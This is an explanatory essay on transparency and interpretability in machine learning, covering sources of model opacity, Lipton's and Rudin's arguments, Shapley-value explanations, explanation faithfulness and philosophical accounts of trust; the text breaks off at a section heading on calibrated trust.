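# Transparency, trust and the limits of human understanding of machine learning models

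## Why learned models are hard to see into, and the claim that openness builds trust

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer works out from examples. A learning program can use the details of enough past apartment sales to find a formula that estimates the price of another apartment from its details, or use many scanned letters to find a rule for telling an A from a B. Lenders use these models to score applicants, hospitals use them to help read scans, and a chatbot is a model that turns text into more text.

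Many of these models are hard to see into, even for the people who built them. One common answer is that their makers should open them up. On this view, the people who use a model, and those whose loan or diagnosis depends on it, would feel comfortable with it and trust it if they could see how it works. Engineers, military funders, standards bodies and technology companies have all said something close to this, often assuming it without argument.

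### From a price formula to a neural network

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, takes his definition of a model from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from data. A model is a function with parameters, meaning adjustable numbers, whose values come from training data:

output = f(input; θ)

A person chooses the general form of the function f, and the data determine its parameters θ. "Learned" means only that θ is determined this way. The same input always gives the same output. This holds even for a chatbot that answers the same question in two different ways, because Shen counts the random numbers it draws as part of its input.

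A model can be very small. For an experiment on how ordinary people use models, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, fitted a formula with two variables to apartment sales on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015:

price = a + $350,000 × (number of bathrooms) + b × (square feet)

The values a and b are constants, like the $350,000. The fitting procedure set all three to bring the formula's prices close to the real ones, and the researchers then rounded them to make them easier to read. The formula accounts for 82% of the variance in the prices, which is respectable for one so short.

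Anyone comfortable with school algebra can read the formula at a glance and see that an extra bathroom adds $350,000, whatever else is true of the apartment. Its flaw is nearly as easy to find, for someone who thinks to look. The formula ignores bedrooms, so it prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than a one-bedroom apartment of the same size with one bathroom, and presumably few buyers would agree. The researchers invented such an apartment to see what people would do with a bad prediction.

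A neural network does the same job using many small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant of its own, and passes on the total, typically after replacing a negative total with zero. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whatever direction reduces the error on the examples. This procedure does not favour numbers that a person could make sense of.

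Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had eight facts about each apartment. A network that passed those facts through a single layer of 100 units and combined the results into a price would have 1,001 numbers, made up of 900 weights and 101 constants. None of them would be how much a bathroom adds to the price. Each unit would combine the number of bathrooms with the other seven facts, and the effect of an extra bathroom would depend on which units had totals above zero, and therefore on everything else about the apartment. A buyer could see all 1,001 numbers and still be unable to answer almost any question they had about the price.

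That network is a toy compared with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, which has 175 billion such numbers. Some later models have more. But engineers were already making the complaint when networks were tiny. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes several of them in its 2013 survey post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. Rodvold wrote in 1999 that developers learn little about why a network produced a given result by inspecting its weights. Kurd wrote in 2005 that a network's behaviour is "scattered across its weights and links".

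People accept opaque models because they often predict better. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, with deep neural networks at one end and decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions) at the other. Their graph of the trade-off was a sketch, not based on measurements, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models did as well as complicated ones. The amount of accuracy lost by using an explainable model seems to vary from task to task.

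### Secrecy, training and scale

Size is only one reason a model may be opaque. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three sources of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*.

The simplest reason learned models are hard to see into is secrecy. A company or government may keep its model to itself, perhaps to protect a trade secret or because spammers or fraudsters would use the details to get around it. Another reason is lack of technical training. Even when the code and mathematics are public, most people don't have the skills to read them. The last reason is the scale of the computation. A learned model may weigh thousands of inputs at once, in combinations that match no concept a person would reason with, so even experts with full access can't understand it. Burrell illustrates this with a network that reads handwritten digits and a spam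 filter.

An estate agency can keep the apartment formula secret, and a reader who has never learned to read equations won't understand it. Scale is the only one of the three problems it avoids. Each problem needs a different remedy. A court can order a bank to hand over its model, and a school can teach statistics, but neither reduces the size of a model with 175 billion numbers.

Methods considered transparent can also become hard to understand at scale. MIRI's post describes the usual view that systems built from logical rules are more transparent than neural networks, but questions whether this holds for large systems. A system with 200 rules may be easy to inspect, but it is much less clear that one with 100,000 rules is. The post raises the same doubt about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence one another's probabilities. If such a diagram has hundreds of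 variables that don't match anything people have a word for, it may be no easier to read than a neural network.

### Who has made the claim

People wanted legible programs before large networks became a problem. In a 1977 passage that MIRI quotes, Margaret Boden wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that humans could keep control. This was a practical request at the time because early AI systems mostly drew inferences from rules that people had written. Gunning and Aha recall that such a system could provide a trace of its steps as the basis for an explanation. They add that these explanations still fell short of what users needed, since a summary of a program's inner workings often doesn't satisfactorily explain why it did something.

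Safety engineers raised similar concerns as learned models spread. Fox, writing in 1993, envied the branches of engineering in which designers can predict how a thing will fail before they build it, and hoped that formal specification might bring AI closer to that. Nusser explained in 2009 that experts in safety-related fields distrusted neural networks, even those that were very accurate on the available data, because nobody could prove that they would perform well on every possible combination of inputs. Both writers had in mind specialists who look inside a system to check it. Kröske and colleagues, also in 2009, came closer to the claim that openness builds trust. They wrote that human operators need to be able to understand a machine intelligence's reasoning in order to trust it.

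DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then funded work based on this claim. It conceived a programme on explainable artificial intelligence in 2015, called for proposals in 2016, began the work in May 2017 and ended it in 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed the programme as it ended in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). The stated goal was to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and on its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA called explainable AI "essential" to this. The abbreviation XAI goes back to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but it caught on among researchers only after DARPA adopted it.

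Gunning and Aha illustrated the aim with a before-and-after picture. In the "before" half, the system tells the user only that this is a cat, with probability 0.93, and the user has questions, including "When can I trust you?" In the "after" half, the system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and the user thinks, "I know when to trust you."

The word "appropriately" influenced the programme's design. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The psychologists described the path from explanation to trust as a series of steps. An explanation changes the user's mental model, the picture in the user's head of how the system behaves. That model may then help or hinder the user's work, and the resulting trust may or may not be appropriate. To measure the steps separately, the psychologists planned to compare people who got explanations,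 partial explanations or none with each other and with people using an ordinary system that could not explain itself. In July 2021, Turek reported 12,700 participants in *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

Standards bodies and companies have put the claim in more sweeping terms. Announcing a draft report in 2020, NIST, the US standards institute, said that people want machines to be able to answer the question "Why did you do that?" and added, "After all, why else would we trust AI's decisions?" It gave the example of loan software, whose designer might want an explanation to improve it, while an applicant might want to learn why the bank had turned her down. The final report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), was more guarded. It allowed that not every AI system may need explanations, and it listed explainability as one of many desirable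 properties, alongside accuracy, reliability and security. Shen collects further examples. Google called interpretability "crucial" to trusting AI systems in its published advice on good practice, and the editors of *Nature Biomedical Engineering* wrote in 2018 that opening up algorithms to interpretation was "a necessary first step" towards trust.

Researchers have noticed that their colleagues often assume openness builds trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that trust came up most often alongside transparency and explainability, generally on the assumption that these would "build trust". In 2021, Kästner and colleagues named this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis, a term that *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) uses in its survey of experiments. Atf and Lewis titled their 2025 meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated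 With Explainability in AI?* *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for a change of direction in the field but still adopts DARPA's definition and its emphasis on the user's trust.

### Five premises

Phillips and colleagues begin their report with a story about one of their fathers, who had cancer. His oncologist described the state of the disease, went through the options and answered his questions. The father felt like a partner with some control, and he trusted the treatment because it had been explained in a way he could understand. Phillips and colleagues suggest that AI systems could support this kind of good bedside manner by explaining their recommendations to physicians.

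It is an appealing story, and it moves quickly. The doctor laid something open, the patient followed it, and following it put him at ease and won his trust. But a hospital that wanted to copy the oncologist would need to know more than that. It would need to know whether patients who get good explanations end up trusting good treatments more than bad ones, or just trust whatever someone has explained to them. It would also want to know whether the doctor's past results, say, would have reassured the father equally well. Carried over to models, the argument has five premises:

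1. Someone can put the workings of the model on view.
2. People who see the workings can understand them.
3. People who understand the workings feel comfortable with the model and trust it.
4. The trust they form tracks the model's real reliability, so that reliable models get more of it and unreliable models less.
5. Nothing else would serve as well.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that openness produces trust. That would be enough for a company that only wanted its customers to stop worrying. Premise 4 is needed to show that the trust is worth having for the customer. Premise 5 makes openness the measure to insist on, rather than one useful measure among others, and NIST nearly states this premise outright in its rhetorical question.

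Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Premise 1 fails if the bank publishes a clear account that leaves out much of what the model computes. Premise 2 fails if the bank publishes the whole model, several million numbers long, and applicants can't understand it. An applicant might understand that the model lowers her score because of her postcode, and trust it less as a result. That would count against premise 3, and Kästner and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation could reveal a problem the user would otherwise have missed. Contrary to premise 4, applicants might trust any model that comes with a clear explanation, even one that is wrong a third of the time. As for premise 5, a public record of how the bank's past decisions turned out might build as much trust with much less effort.

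If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. They are surely not independent, so the figure only illustrates how much less likely a set of plausible premises can be than any one of them. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. People might trust a model more after seeing its workings, without understanding any of them, just because someone took the trouble to show them. Premise 2 would then be false and trust would still rise, but there would be less reason to expect that trust to follow the model's reliability.

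## What it means for a model to be transparent

The first of the five premises, that someone can put a model's workings on view, sounds like the easiest to satisfy. But people use the word "transparency" for at least four things. A bank that scores loan applicants with a model might call itself transparent because it does any of the following:

- tells applicants that it uses a model
- publishes the model's code or weights
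- uses a model whose computation a person can follow from the application to the score
- gives each applicant an explanation of her own score

The bank can do any one of these without the others. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The courts' use of it is public knowledge, but its formula is a trade secret. The Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, did almost the opposite and released the weights of two models, one with 27 million numbers and one with 213 million. Outsiders can now run and test both models, which is useful, but 213 million numbers are too many for anyone to read. A bank can also give out explanations while keeping its model secret, because it can produce them in-house.

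A call for transparency therefore means little until someone says which kind. Papantonis and Belle (2023) cite a survey in *Model Transparency* of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, 73 of which call for transparency. They add that AI researchers have mostly worked on the technical side, meaning readable models and explanations, and less on how people should use them.

### Lipton's three notions

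*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, by the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, distinguishes three meanings of "a person can follow the computation". Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, number and calculation makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will always settle on the same solution.

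Three kinds of model do very differently on these tests:

| | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | Yes | Yes | Depends on the training method |
| Linear formula, 1,000 inputs | Barely | Yes, with care | Yes |
| Neural network | Only if tiny | No | No |

Rudin gives a model short enough to print in full. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

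1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is a rule list, which amounts to a decision tree with a single long branch. Anyone can run it in seconds, and every line has a plain meaning. Training is less simple. Common methods add one condition at a time, choosing whatever helps most at that moment, and may use 200 conditions where five would do as well. CORELS, the program that produced Rudin's list, instead finds the list with the lowest possible value of

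share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, and prove it was the best.

A linear formula with 1,000 inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need nearly three hours for one prediction. Each weight does have a meaning, which is the change in the output when that input rises by one and the other 999 stay the same. But a weight can change depending on which other inputs the formula includes. Lipton points out that in a formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether old age is also an input. A linear formula does best on algorithmic transparency, because mathematicians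 can prove that its training will reach a unique solution.

The 100-unit network for apartment prices has 900 weights, so a patient person could work through it slightly faster than through the linear formula. This supports Lipton's remark that a compact network may be more transparent than an unwieldy linear model. However, the network fails the other two tests. Its weights mean nothing individually, though researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for meaningful parts at a higher level, and nobody can guarantee in advance that its training will work on a new problem.

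Lipton notes that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency. A patient can't step through the calculations in an oncologist's brain. The oncologist can give an account after the fact, and much of the research on explaining models tries to produce something similar.

### How to explain one output

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) names counterfactual, example-based and feature-attribution explanations as the three most common types in decision-support tools. Suppose the bank's model has turned down an applicant and she asks why.

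To make a counterfactual explanation for a rejected loan applicant, the bank changes facts in her application and runs each altered version through the model. Of the versions the model accepts, the bank reports the one closest to her real application. It might tell her that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This is true of the model, since the bank ran that case. But someone had to decide what "closest" means, and there is no natural way to weigh $1,000 of debt against another year in the same job. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, depending on circumstances that aren't in the data.

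An example-based explanation shows the applicant similar cases, much as doctors justify treatments by pointing to case studies. If the model is a neural network, the bank can run her application through it and record the outputs of one layer as a list of numbers. It then does the same for every past applicant and shows her the few whose lists are closest to hers, but she still doesn't learn how she resembles them.

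A nearest-neighbour model predicts directly from the most similar past cases, so showing those cases shows how it made the prediction. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) calls this the classic form of explanation by example.

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the output. For images, the usual form is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Another method, from Ribeiro and colleagues, works on any model. For the loan applicant, the bank would create many slightly altered copies of her application, run them through the model, fit a short linear formula to the scores and report the formula's weights. The formula describes the model only for applications similar to hers, and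 someone has to choose how similar they must be.

### The Shapley value

The most principled way of dividing the credit comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide what a team earns among its members. To apply his method to a model, let N be the set of its n inputs, and let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are available. The share of input i is then

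φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S.

The formula gives the change in the model's output when input i is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The fraction is the proportion of those orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

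Averaging over so many sets is necessary because an input's effect depends on the other inputs. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) illustrates this with the word "not", whose importance in a sentence can't be judged without the words around it. The averaging also takes a lot of computation. Eight inputs have 256 subsets, and 1,000 inputs have more than anyone could ever run, so in practice programs estimate the shares or use shortcuts. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap, for example with an average value, and the shares depend on what it uses.

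One model gives an applicant a score of 10 if her income is high and her debt is low, and 0 otherwise. A second model gives 5 points for high income and 5 for low debt. This applicant has both advantages, and calling one "missing" means supposing that she lacks it.

| | Both-or-nothing model: income adds | Debt adds | 5 + 5 model: income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income comes first | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
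| Debt comes first | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two explanations are identical, but the models score people differently. If the applicant lost her high income, her score would fall to 5 under the additive model and to 0 under the both-or-nothing model. Someone with a low income and high debt could gain 5 points under the additive model by paying off the debt, but would gain none under the both-or-nothing model.

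Dividing the credit differently wouldn't reveal the interaction, because the explanation has only one number for each input. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists the standard conditions behind the Shapley value. The shares must add up to the whole change in output. Inputs that contribute equally must get equal shares, and an input that never changes the output must get zero. If one model is the sum of two others, its shares must be the sums of theirs. Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions, and in the example the first two are enough to force the answer 5 and 5.

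The same thing happens in less artificial formulas. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input is 1 but averages 0 in the population. All three get the same share, although changing X₂ or X₃ would affect the output twice as much as changing X₁. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a case where every input gets an equal share whatever its value, and calls the method "conceptually limited for non-additive models".

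One remedy is to credit pairs of inputs as well as single inputs. For the both-or-nothing model, the index that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose gives 0 to income, 0 to debt and 10 to the pair. For the additive model it gives 5, 5 and 0, so the two models now get different scores. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a similar way to separate the effects of single inputs from those of pairs in models built from decision trees.

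The number of groups grows quickly with the number of inputs. Eight inputs form 28 pairs, and 1,000 inputs form 499,500, even before counting groups of three. *Faith-Shap* (2022) also explains that the natural versions of Shapley's conditions for groups of inputs no longer determine a single way to divide the credit, so the choice of method affects the explanation the applicant receives.

### Faithfulness

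An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model computed. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish a closely related idea, descriptive accuracy, from the accuracy of the model's predictions. The distinction matters because an explanation of a bad model can still be faithful.

It is easy to mistake agreement for faithfulness. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and doesn't use race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, someone could write a second model that uses race and gives nearly the same predictions. It would then "explain" a prediction by the defendant's race, which the original model never considered. Rudin thinks that something like this went wrong in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended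 on race. (Whether COMPAS has unfair effects is a separate question, and a model can have them without using race.)

Some explanations contain too little information for their faithfulness to matter much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Both show roughly which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

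An explanation in words may not describe how a model made its decision. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and another learned to produce the explanations that human players had given. The training did not reward the second model for describing how the first one chose. The reasoning that chatbots write out before they answer raises a similar doubt.

The Shapley values in the loan example are correct averages, and a reader who knew exactly what they averaged over would interpret them correctly. But taking them to mean that high income is worth 5 points would be a mistake. An explanation can therefore be true and still lead most people to a false belief about the model.

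### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes that in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, people should mostly stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. She argues that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. An imperfect explanation will mislead people in some cases, and they won't know which. A readable model avoids this because it serves as its own explanation. She also argues that readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, so opaque models offer little benefit to justify the risk.

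Being incomplete doesn't make an explanation wrong. The counterfactual about $1,000 of debt, for example, leaves things out but contains no falsehoods. Rudin also argues that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, nobody can trust them, and therefore nobody can trust the model. The conclusion about the model doesn't follow, since people might have other grounds for trusting it, such as a long record of correct predictions. Still, explanations that are wrong a tenth of the time, with no sign of which ones, are a poor basis for deciding whether to keep someone in jail.

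She also has practical reasons. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who could read the formula would see that and adjust for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. A rule list with two or three inputs leaves much less room for error.

Rudin draws her evidence on accuracy from three cases. The four-line rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for an opaque model plus an explanation, but a readable model that performed just as well won one of the prizes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Readable results helped far more, because they exposed errors in the data that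 the team could then correct.

Rudin also suggests why accurate readable models might be common. With limited data, it is often impossible to tell which of many different models is best. She calls the models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular dataset has such a model or that anyone can find it.

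COMPAS is weaker evidence than it first appears. Rudin says that experts designed it without machine learning, and that it would be readable if its owner published it. A few rules can match it, which suggests that the courts are paying for secrecy, but this doesn't show that a few rules can match a strong neural network. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, which found readable and standard learning methods about equally accurate at predicting repeat offending.

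### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in recognising images. In response, she proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones but harder to train. Lipton objects more broadly that developing transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care, if opaque models would lead to better treatment.

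Much of the later work on tabular data supported Rudin's view. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, evaluated a new generation of additive models, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the findings as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a limited loss of accuracy across 16 biopharmaceutical tasks and cites a study of policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that matched opaque models on some datasets. However, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes accuracy and interpretability as generally in conflict.

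The picture changes with a newer kind of opaque model, the tabular foundation model. This is a neural network that learns once, typically from millions of made-up tables, and can then make predictions for a new table just by reading its labelled rows. These models now lead *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets that uses Elo ratings, as chess does. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means that a model should win about 91% of its comparisons. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the ratings as of October 2026, including these:

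| Model | Type | Elo | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM | Large collection of decision trees | 1,411 | 17% |
| EBM | Readable additive model | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear | Linear formula | 988 | 34% |

The last three are in their strongest versions. The gap between EBM and LightGBM means LightGBM should win about 71% of the time, but the error figures suggest it usually wins by a small margin. This is roughly what Rudin would have predicted, since boosted trees like LightGBM were the opaque models she had in mind. Against Kumo-Tabular, EBM should lose about 98% of the time, and by a larger margin. On the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a quantity, the best model's error was on average 16% lower than EBM's. If EBM were typically off by $100,000 on an apartment's price, the best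 model would be off by about $84,000.

So readable models are now somewhat less accurate on typical tables, although whether the difference matters depends on the decision. The benchmark's datasets are fixed, so it also leaves out the advantage that Rudin found in New York, where people could read a model, notice a mistake in the data and try again. The new models may also help to produce readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* describes GAMformer, a 2024 system in which a foundation model computes the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

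Rudin proposed two policies. The stronger would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. On the 2026 figures, a company could often escape the ban by showing that its opaque model is slightly more accurate. The weaker policy would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This seems more useful now that there is often a real difference to report. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was reliably best at sorting cases into classes, so a bank would have to try several before it could tell applicants how much less accurate a readable model would be.

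## Comfort, trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A bank that gives up some accuracy for a readable model presumably expects something in return, usually that people will feel comfortable with the model and trust it. Comfort and trust are different, and people easily confuse both with doing what the model recommends.

- **Comfort** is a feeling of ease about the use of a model. A person can have it without any opinion on how reliable the model is.
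- **Trust** is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something for a particular purpose when it could fail.
- **Reliance** is the observable act of following the model's output.
- **Trustworthiness** is a property of the model, that of deserving trust for a stated purpose.

Suppose a loan officer has approved whatever the bank's model recommends for years. He has never compared its scores with how the loans turned out, or considered that the model might be wrong. He is comfortable with the model and relies on it, but whether he trusts it depends on the definition. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, would say that he doesn't. They follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought that trust requires seeing a risk and accepting it. In his view, someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never considers taking one, has confidence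 rather than trust. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), allows for unconscious trust, at least between people. She compares trust to air, which people notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted.

A second loan officer thinks the model is bad at judging self-employed applicants, but the bank has ordered her to follow it. She relies on it as completely as her colleague does but doesn't trust it. People can also trust a machine without relying on it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of machines, mentions operators who trust an automatic controller but don't have time to switch it on.

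An auditor reads and fully understands the formula for New York apartment prices. She notices that it ignores the number of bedrooms, so she forbids her firm to use it. Transparency led her to distrust the formula, but it did not change how trustworthy the formula is. The formula may be quite trustworthy for ordinary apartments but not at all for one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms.

### What trust rests on

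Baier distinguishes trusting people, which she takes to mean depending on their goodwill, from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they weren't counting on any concern for them. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him not to want his customers harmed.

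This account gives explanation no direct role, but Baier proposes a moral test that involves a kind of openness. A trust relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about it. A husband who relies on his wife's fear of him fails the test, and so does a wife who relies on her husband's gullibility. Relying on someone's love or professional pride usually passes. A bank would fail the test if it gave out explanations only because customers stop asking questions once they see a chart, since customers who learned this would probably start asking again. But Baier doesn't recommend applying the test everywhere. "Trust is a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", she writes, even if the roots were healthy.

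Other philosophers doubt that goodwill separates trust from reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. It also notes that people seem to trust strangers without presuming that those strangers have any goodwill. Katherine Hawley rejected the goodwill condition, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

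Mayer and colleagues treat goodwill as one of several grounds for trust. They define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the party. How much people trust someone depends partly on their general inclination to trust and partly on whether they see ability, benevolence and integrity in the other party. An employee might hesitate to tell a competent, honest mentor about her mistakes if he has no particular attachment to her. Predictability isn't enough for trust, because people don't want to bring bad news to a boss who predictably punishes them for it.

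Mayer and colleagues review several earlier theories that include openness as a factor in trust, and they treat it as a sign of benevolence or integrity. On this view, a bank might gain trust by publishing its model because publishing looks honest, even if no customer can understand any of it.

Lee and See adapt these grounds to machines. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built the machine and whether people are using it as intended.

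Explanation belongs under process. Lee and See expect operators to trust a machine if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem able to do the job. The auditor's case met the first condition but not the second. They also think trust guides people most when a machine is too complex to understand completely, which makes trust partly a substitute for understanding. Still, they suggest a simpler and less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice, because people will know when to trust it. This reason to prefer readable models holds even if they are less accurate than opaque ones, whereas Rudin's argument largely requires them to be as accurate.

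Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, build on Hawley's idea that trust concerns commitments. In their account, a person trusts a model if she believes it can keep a particular contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment, so an applicant can trust the bank's model to predict defaults but distrust it on fairness to women. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Shen expresses this capability as a probability, given the evidence about the model's behaviour. But people may wrongly believe that a model can keep a contract, so contractual trust need not be appropriate, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) stresses.

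Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If someone trusts a model because its interface looks professional, her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, since she would also trust a bad model with the same interface.

A doctor can earn warranted trust by citing respectable studies or by having a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues compare explanations of a model to the citations, and test results to the record. An explanation produces warranted trust only if the user understands how the model actually reasons and that reasoning matches her own idea of how the task should be done. A patient who knows no medicine gains little from a short decision tree for choosing a cancer drug, even if it's easy to read, because she can't tell good rules from bad ones. So even if people can understand a model's workings, as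 premise 2 claims, that wouldn't be enough for an explanation to produce warranted trust.

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is a necessary condition for trust. That is hard to reconcile with trusting a doctor on their record alone. He also accepts that current methods of making models transparent leave them opaque to most observers, and thinks improving the social and technical system around the AI would be more fruitful.

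### Can anyone trust a machine?

Trusting a model looks impossible by Baier's standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an alarm clock that breaks may disappoint its owner but doesn't betray him. A price formula, like a clock, has no goodwill. The definition from Mayer and colleagues also applies only to a party that seems to act with a will of its own.

Shen accepts that a model is a tool but still speaks of trusting it. Shen argues that a model is a deterministic function with no moral agency, so benevolence and integrity don't apply to it, and trust concerns only what it can do and how consistently. Questions about motives are then about the people who deploy the model. Determinism seems irrelevant, since a person whose every act had a prior cause could still be kind. The better reason is that a model, such as a price formula, has no concern for what happens to the buyer.

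Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intentions, but point out that people treat it as though it did. They think "trust" is the right word when the user sees the system that way, and "reliance" is the right word otherwise. Lee and See add that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people are more likely to attribute motives to it as it takes on human features such as speech.

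Lee and See also describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) that compares the two attitudes. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller. Some knew it was automatic, while others thought it was another human operator. Those who thought they were dealing with a person were more likely to hand over the pump if they thought they themselves seemed untrustworthy. This made no difference to those who knew it was a machine, whose decisions depended more strongly on how much they trusted it. People's attitude to machines apparently resembles trust enough to guide what they do, but doesn't include concern about what the other side thinks of them.

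Much of this dispute is about which attitudes should be called "trust". Anyone who reserves the word for people can read "trust in a model" as confident reliance, and the evidence on whether openness increases it will be the same. Reserving the word for people does have one practical advantage, because it directs complaints to the organization using the model. An applicant whom a bank's model wrongly rejects can reasonably feel that the bank let her down.

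### Calibrated trust

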